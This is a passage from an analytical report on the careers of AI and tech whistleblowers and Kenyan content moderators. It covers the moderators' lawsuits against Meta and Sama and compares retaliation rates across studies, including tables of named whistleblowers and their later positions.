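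The allegation about the redundancies looks weaker. Sama says it decided for strategic reasons to leave this kind of work and chose not to renew a $3.9 million contract with Meta. If so, Meta did not start the process. But Nothias writes that Meta decided to close the Nairobi operation.

The hiring allegation is more specific than almost any other claim of blacklisting in the technology industry. Eisenstat inferred from unanswered messages and a donation that companies were avoiding her. The moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them, so Meta's messages to Majorel could prove or disprove the claim. The dates of any applications would also help. If Majorel rejected qualified former Sama moderators while it was still recruiting, that would fit a ban, but rejections after it had filled the posts would fit Majorel's account.

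One instruction of this kind could do a lot of damage. A researcher rejected by OpenAI can apply to Anthropic or Google, but a moderator in Nairobi who reads Tigrinya may have only one or two possible employers, both working for the same few clients.

### The Kenyan rulings and the position in 2026

Meta argued in both cases that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it was a foreign company with no presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The courts spent most of the next two years on that question.

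| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | The labour court refuses to remove Meta from Motaung's case |
| 20 April 2023 | The labour court finds that it can hear the moderators' case |
| 2 June 2023 | The labour court calls Meta the moderators' true employer and temporarily blocks the dismissals |
| 7 December 2023 | The labour court refuses to hold Meta in contempt |
| 23 January 2024 | The labour court lets Motaung serve his claim on Meta abroad |
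| 20 September 2024 | The Court of Appeal agrees that Meta can face trial in Kenya |

In February, the judge said only that it would be premature to remove Meta from the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). The April ruling matters more for contract workers elsewhere, because the Employment and Labour Relations Court held that a company in control of workers can violate their rights even without a contract with them. The court also held that the alleged violations had taken place in Kenya.

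The June orders went further than anything an AI whistleblower has won in the United States. The judge extended the moderators' contracts, told the companies to provide proper psychiatric care, and forbade retaliation over the lawsuit. He also barred Meta and Majorel from rejecting qualified applicants because they had worked through Sama.

The orders seem to have helped much less in practice. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* said that Sama and Meta disobeyed them, though the court later declined to find Meta in contempt. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that in September 2024 the Court of Appeal set aside the orders on working conditions. The companies had argued that the judge had decided disputed facts before a trial. The moderators could continue their case, but they lost much of the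 protection the orders had given them while it was under way.

Meta agreed in August 2023 to mediation under a former chief justice of Kenya, but the settlement talks failed that October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of "buying time".

In March 2026, Nothias said both cases were free to go to trial, and no judgment on the main claims has been widely reported since. By December, more than seven years had passed since Motaung's dismissal, whereas Krupski waited three years for a ruling on his dismissal by Tesla.

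It is unclear how much the moderators could win. AP reported in 2024 that 185 of them were seeking $1.6 billion, about $8.6 million each. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that they wanted 1 million Kenyan shillings each, roughly $8,000. The smaller figure may be only part of the claim, but the larger one may have been confused with a figure from a separate case over violence in Ethiopia. In that case, other people are demanding that Meta pay for a fund for victims of online hate, which Nothias puts at 1.6 billion.

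More workers have come forward in a further lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Thirty former Meta moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, over claims of trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026, The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

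The Kenyan government has reasons to be cautious about such regulation. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, notes that President William Ruto has promised a million jobs through IT-enabled services and is relying on companies like Sama to provide them.

### Organisations founded by data workers

The Alliance broke up after Motaung's dismissal and never became a union. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Motaung helped set it up, with support from an established Kenyan union, the Communication Workers Union, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Its members come from several contractors, which could help if a client moves its work from one to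 another. The union has no publicly known pay agreement with any of the companies, and no more recent membership figure is publicly known.

Okinyi and Mathenge founded Techworker Community Africa, which campaigns for better treatment of data labellers and content moderators. Its income is not widely known. Gebru's institute, by comparison, started with $3.7 million from American foundations.

Mathenge and Kauna Malgwi, a former Sama moderator from Nigeria who is among those suing Meta, have tried to use data protection law to find out what companies hold about them. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya new report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*, Teleperformance, a contractor where Mathenge had worked in customer service, sent him very little data, some of it inaccurate. Sama gave Malgwi an incomplete file. Facebook's reply to her indicated that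 Sama had passed it data about her. This does not make Meta her employer, but it casts some doubt on Meta's claim that it had no part in the moderators' employment.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that a separate group, the Data Labelers Association, helped survey Kenyan data workers about pay and conditions while Meta was withdrawing from the country. Surveys like this could eventually show how data workers fare in general, which a few prominent lawsuits can't.

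### Prospects compared with those of laboratory researchers

The largest difference is in savings. If Kokotajlo had lost his OpenAI equity, his family would still have had at least $300,000, or about 57 years of Motaung's take-home pay at Sama. A researcher with that much money can turn down a settlement or wait for a suitable job. One moderator told Perrigo that he sometimes wanted to resign but then asked himself what his baby would eat.

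Data workers are also easier to replace, at least individually. Sama's executives told the Alliance that many people wanted the workers' jobs. Even educated workers face this problem. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023), for example, describes a moderator it calls Wabe, who had taught science to university students before he joined Sama. Fluency in a less common African language gives some workers more bargaining power, but only if they act together, as Motaung had argued.

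Access to legal help is less unequal than pay. Foxglove, a British nonprofit, and the Kenyan law firm Nzili and Sumbi have supported both Motaung and the larger group, whose members can share the cost of one case. Korbak, Balesni and Wang could probably afford lawyers more easily, but each has only two colleagues with the same complaint. The Kenyan cases still depend on a few lawyers and donors, while Meta can afford to appeal every ruling.

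Publicity helps researchers more than labellers. A well-known critic of OpenAI may attract job offers or grants, but bad press about a contractor can drive away its clients. A Lufthansa subsidiary stopped working with Sama after Perrigo's first article. Most of the workers he interviewed withheld their names, which protected their jobs but meant that sympathetic future employers and donors would not know who they were.

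Many of the moderators who sued were foreigners on work permits, and some were refugees who could not safely go home. After he was dismissed, Motaung had three weeks to find another job or leave Kenya, and the only large employer he knew there was the one that had dismissed him. Foreign AI researchers in the United States can face a similar threat, since those on the common H-1B visa usually have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. But they have a good chance of finding one, because companies compete for their skills.

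## How common each outcome is

Nobody knows what share of AI whistleblowers lose their jobs, find new ones or leave the field. No register lists the people who have raised concerns, and companies don't publish how many of them they later dismissed. The available evidence comes from AIWI's collection of AI cases, surveys of whistleblowers in other industries, and the careers of people whose names became public.

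### AIWI's case collection

AIWI first searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It then concentrated on cases about AI safety or frontier AI companies, and by March 2026 it had published six named cases and 16 anonymous ones. It worked from public material such as news articles, company documents and records of congressional hearings. It asked the whistleblowers to review the case studies, although some did not reply. It did not ask the companies to comment, so any mistakes are more likely to favour the whistleblower.

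AIWI does advocacy as well as research. When it campaigned for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. AIWI wants stronger laws, which gives it a reason to stress retaliation. But it also hopes insiders will read the cases before deciding whether to speak, which gives it a reason not to frighten them off.

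AIWI concludes that personal outcomes "are not universally negative". Of the six people it names, four (Kokotajlo, Gebru, Poulson and Haugen) founded organisations, and Jones was still at Microsoft in March 2026. Krupski won in court against Tesla but remained unemployed.

AIWI counts three founders, not four, in its announcement of the collection. It includes only organisations now active in holding AI companies to account, so it probably left out Haugen's, which has shown little recent activity. On either count, only Krupski is known to be out of work. But AIWI's conclusion would be true if even one of 70 cases had a good outcome, and a person's latest position doesn't show what they went through to reach it.

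Journalists reported the 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. What happened to most of the sources is unknown, so the share of all 22 cases that ended in unemployment could be anywhere from 5 per cent (one case), if none of the 16 sources became unemployed, to 77 per cent (17 cases), if all of them did.

A case can also cover more than one person. One of the anonymous cases involves more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI, and one of the named cases covers all 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter.

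### Studies of people already known as whistleblowers

The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe published one of the most widely repeated studies in 1999. In the interview *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (Joshi, 2005), Rothschild explained how they found participants. In the early 1990s, the American magazine *Parade* printed the phone number of a support service for whistleblowers. The man who ran the service received nearly 1,000 calls and shared the callers' numbers, which became the basis of the sample.

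The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. Of the whistleblowers who had reported only inside their organisation, 69 per cent were fired or forced to resign or retire, compared with 84 per cent of those who had gone outside. This doesn't prove that going outside increases the risk of losing one's job, because some people go to a newspaper only after their employer has fired them for an internal report.

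These results still circulate in advice to technology workers. Tech Worker Handbook's *Job and Financial Security* cites a law journal for the claim that 69 per cent of whistleblowers lost their job or had to retire, and that 64 per cent were blacklisted. The 69 per cent matches Rothschild's figure for internal reporters, so it probably comes from the same callers. If so, the handbook gives people who plan to speak publicly the lower of Rothschild's two figures, which understates their risk.

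Eisenstadt and Pacella cite four works for the claim that most whistleblowers never work in their field again. According to their descriptions, one gives examples of ruined careers, two discuss blacklisting or the difficulty of finding another job, and one mentions a study in which two thirds of internal whistleblowers had been blacklisted. None of these descriptions includes a count of whistleblowers who left their field for good.

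Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with frauds rather than whistleblowers. They took shareholder lawsuits against large American companies between 1996 and 2004, removed the weak ones, and were left with 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each fraud to light. This test is stricter than the usual meaning of "whistleblower", so they credit the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not to Sherron Watkins, its best-known whistleblower.

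In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee alleged that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had been given significantly different duties. Employees revealed 17 per cent of the frauds, at most 37 cases, and in 45 per cent of those the employee was not individually named. The 82 per cent is therefore a share of at most about 20 cases.

It also combines losing a job with keeping one on worse terms. *Survey Says…Whistleblowers Are The Best at Finding Corporate Fraud* (2008), Whistleblower Network News' summary of an earlier version of the study, gives 82 per cent as the share who were forced out or quit under duress, without mentioning changed duties or that these were allegations.

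The 30 famous cases that Beri and Baker examined had more mixed results. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, helped those of 17 to 30 per cent, and made little or no difference to the rest. Their example of someone who benefited is Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by an American energy company. She had never worked for the company, so it could not dismiss her.

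### Surveys of ordinary employees

A survey of the whole workforce avoids some of these problems, because it reaches people whose reports never became news. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) describes a survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, selected to reflect the working population. A quarter had been aware of misconduct in the past year. Of those, 64 per cent (roughly 1,900 people) had spoken up, and 46 per cent of the people who spoke up said they had suffered retaliation or some other personal disadvantage.

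The rate was 52 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 33 per cent among those aged 55 or over, which is a bad sign for the AI industry because it has many young staff. The rate also varied by country, and was 29 per cent in Britain, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*.

"Retaliation or disadvantage" can mean much less than dismissal, and its measured rate depends heavily on the definition. *Whistling While They Work 2* (2019), a research project led from Griffith University in Australia, drew on 17,778 people in 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations. HRM Online reports that 82 per cent of the whistleblowers described some negative effect, a category that includes stress, while 42 per cent said their organisation had treated them badly. Managers who had seen such cases said that in 34 per cent of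 them the whistleblower suffered harassment or direct harm to their job.

Results also vary between rounds of the same survey. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, regularly asks employees who reported misconduct whether they suffered retaliation for it. Its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reports that in the United States 22 per cent said yes in 2013 and 44 per cent in the survey published in 2018. *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a briefing from the Office of Internal Audit and Ethics of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, quotes a figure of 79 per cent for 2020. The true rate of retaliation is unlikely to have more than tripled in seven years, so some of the rise probably reflects changes in the questions, in who answered, or in what people call retaliation. The association's worldwide figure was 46 per cent in both 2020 and 2023, as Jaeger notes.

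*Whistle-blowers face retaliation* reports a much lower rate among internal auditors, whose job includes reporting problems. Only about 8 per cent of those who responded to a survey said they had experienced retaliation. AI safety researchers have a similar duty to report problems, so auditors may be a better comparison for them than callers to a support line. The comparison is imperfect, though, because auditors usually report breaches of settled rules to managers who have asked to hear about them.

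| Study | How the researchers found people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rothschild and Miethe | Callers to a support line | 69 per cent of internal and 84 per cent of external whistleblowers lost their job |
| Dyck and colleagues | News reports of alleged frauds | 82 per cent of named employees alleged job loss or changed duties |
| Beri and Baker | Lists of famous whistleblowers | 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation, 20 to 30 per cent unjust dismissal |
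| Institute of Business Ethics | Sample of the working population | 46 per cent reported retaliation or disadvantage |
| Survey of internal auditors | Members of one profession | About 8 per cent reported retaliation |

The first three rows have the highest rates, and they come from people who were already known as whistleblowers or had asked for help. Waatea News' *Whistleblowers Paying the Price as Ombudsman Survey Exposes Workplace Retaliation* reports that about a third of New Zealanders who had reported serious wrongdoing at work in the previous year said they lost their job as a result. This result fits the pattern less well, possibly because it covers only serious wrongdoing, while the surveys with a broader scope also count reports of everyday bullying.

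### What staff at AI companies expect

No widely reported survey gives the share of AI company staff who are afraid to speak out. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* refers to anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation. AIWI has been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers barriers to raising concerns and includes questions only an insider could answer, to screen out impostors. Its results have not been widely reported, and they may overstate how common fear is, because people who choose to answer a whistleblowing organisation may be more worried than their colleagues.

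*Call on AI Companies* quotes one of the current and former insiders AIWI has interviewed, who expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that expectation is common and correct, a count of dismissals will miss most of the retaliation at AI companies. An earlier American study of a large, mostly civilian military unit gives the expectation some support. Among employees who reported retaliation, 15 per cent described a poor appraisal and 14 per cent closer scrutiny by management, according to INFORMS, an association for researchers in management and related fields.

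### How selection changes the numbers

Suppose 100 AI workers speak out, and three years later 40 of them are still out of work. The 60 who are working again give talks and appear on staff pages, so a researcher can trace 48 of them. Most of the other 40 no longer speak publicly, and the researcher traces only 16. Unemployment among the 64 people traced is 25 per cent, although the true rate for all 100 is 40 per cent.

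Public cases can also overstate the risk of dismissal if employees who are dismissed are more likely to become known. Suppose that 1,000 employees raise a concern with a manager and the company dismisses 100 of them. Half of those dismissed go to a journalist or a court, while 2 per cent of the 900 who kept their jobs become known. The public then hears about 50 people who were dismissed and 18 who were not. Dismissals make up 74 per cent of the cases the public hears about, but 10 per cent of all cases.

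In both examples, the observed odds of an outcome are the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely people with that outcome are to become known than people without it. In the second example, the true odds of dismissal are 1 to 9. Dismissed employees are 25 times as likely to become known, so the observed odds are 25 to 9.

We can run the same calculation backwards on real surveys. A third of the New Zealanders lost their jobs, which is odds of 1 to 2. For Rothschild's internal reporters, the odds were about 2.2 to 1. If the two groups were otherwise alike, selection would explain the whole gap if people who had lost their jobs were about four and a half times as likely to ring the support line as those who had kept them. That seems plausible for a service meant for people in trouble. The groups also differ in country and decade, among other things, so the calculation shows only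 that selection could explain the gap.

The known AI cases probably exaggerate the risk of dismissal, because whistleblowers who are dismissed are more likely to become known. They probably also understate long-term unemployment, because people who do well are easier to follow afterwards. These distortions affect different figures, so they don't cancel out.

### The named AI whistleblowers

The table below lists 28 named people who fit the definition of an AI whistleblower, in rough date order. It includes some who dispute the label, such as Jacob Coxon, and some whose employers deny punishing them for a warning. The year is when the person gave the warning, left or sued.

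| Person | Company | Year | Immediate result | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | 2018 | Resigned | Runs Tech Inquiry |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | 2020 | Dismissed (Google says she resigned) | Runs DAIR |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google | 2021 | Dismissed | Hugging Face, as of 2025 |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | 2021 | Dismissed | Unemployed, as of AIWI's case study |
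| Satrajit Chatterjee | Google | 2022 | Dismissed | Unknown |
| Blake Lemoine | Google | 2022 | Dismissed | MIMIO.ai in 2023, then unclear |
| Mophat Okinyi | Sama, for OpenAI | 2023 | Project had already ended | Co-founded Techworker Community Africa |
| Richard Mathenge | Sama, for OpenAI | 2023 | Project had already ended | Co-founded Techworker Community Africa |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | 2023 | Kept his job | Microsoft, as of March 2026 |
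| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | 2024 | Dismissed | Runs an investment fund |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | Resigned | Runs the AI Futures Project |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | 2024 | Resigned | Joined Anthropic |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | 2024 | Resigned | Anthropic |
| Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI | 2024 | Resigned | Technical post, employer undisclosed |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | 2024 | Had already left | Anthropic |
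| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | 2024 | Had already left | Alignment Research Center |
| Ramana Kumar | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Had already left | Open-source project, pay unknown |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Kept his job | Google DeepMind |
| Suchir Balaji | OpenAI | 2024 | Had already left | Died in November 2024 |
| Robert Gruendel | Figure AI | 2025 | Dismissed | Unknown, suing |
| Devin Kim | xAI | 2025 | Dismissed | President of the Center for AI Safety, suing |
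| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI | 2026 | Dismissed | Unknown |
| Traci Tamiko Eto | Mayo Clinic | 2026 | Dismissed | Unknown, suing |
| Briahna O'Neill | Wisk | 2026 | Dismissed | Unknown, suing |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | 2026 | Resigned | Campaigning, no new job reported |
| Tomek Korbak | OpenAI | 2026 | Dismissed | No new job reported |
| Mikita Balesni | OpenAI | 2026 | Dismissed | No new job reported |
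| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | 2026 | Dismissed | No new job reported |

Fourteen of the 28 were dismissed, six resigned, six had already left or finished the work in question, and two kept their jobs. Their later positions divide as follows:

| Latest known position | People | Of whom dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2 | 0 |
| Another frontier AI company | 3 | 0 |
| Another organisation | 5 | 3 |
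| Own organisation or firm | 6 | 2 |
| Unemployed | 1 | 1 |
| No paid work publicly known | 10 | 8 |
| Died | 1 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 28 have had a job or run an organisation since they spoke out, and only Krupski is known to be unemployed. These figures don't show that AI whistleblowers nearly always recover, because eight of the ten people with no known work were dismissed by their companies, and the careers of dismissed people matter most to the question. Of the 14 who were dismissed, five are known to have found or created work. Since the eight may have done so too, the true number could be from five to 13, or 36 to 93 per cent.

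Part of this gap exists because some people have had less time to find work. Four of the six people dismissed before 2025 later found work, but Kim is the only one known to have done so among the eight whose dismissal or lawsuit dates from 2025 or 2026. Some of the others may have jobs that journalists haven't reported, or may be waiting for a court case to end.

### What the count leaves out

Another 11 people spoke out mainly about social networks or about their own or colleagues' treatment at work:

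| Person | Company | Immediate result | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaël Eisenstat | Facebook | Had already left | Research centre at New York University |
| Meredith Whittaker | Google | Says Google told her to drop AI ethics work, then left | Runs Signal |
| Claire Stapleton | Google | Says Google demoted her, then left | Unclear |
| Daniel Motaung | Sama, for Meta | Dismissed | Suing Meta and Sama |
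| Jason White | Sama, for Meta | Dismissed | Unclear |
| Ifeoma Ozoma | Pinterest | Had already left | Founded Earthseed |
| Sophie Zhang | Facebook | Dismissed | Unclear |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Left | Founded Beyond the Screen |
| Anika Collier Navaroli | Twitter | Left | Academia |
| Arturo Béjar | Meta | Had already left | Looking for clients a year after going public |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams | Facebook | Dismissed | Suing Meta |

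Adding them would lower the share dismissed only slightly, from 50 to 46 per cent. Adding Google's 28 Project Nimbus protesters to the original 28 would raise it to 75 per cent.

Some of the 28 people's cases are also linked. Seven people signed the same letter, and three lost their jobs in the same set of dismissals. Twelve worked at OpenAI and seven at Google or Google DeepMind, so most of the count comes from two companies. Five of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases concern xAI, but only one person in the table worked there, which suggests that xAI's critics have been more careful to hide their names or less able to bear the consequences of being named.

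Anonymity hides both good and bad outcomes. A source whom the company never identifies may keep the job for years without being counted as a success. Of the 28 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, four sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Confidential settlements also hide outcomes. None of the 28 is publicly known to have settled, but a settlement kept secret would not appear in the public record.

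To measure how much their warnings harmed these people, a researcher would have to compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who saw the same problems and said nothing. Complete information about the people who gave warnings would not be enough, because some of those colleagues also resigned, lost their jobs or moved to Anthropic, and nobody has counted them.
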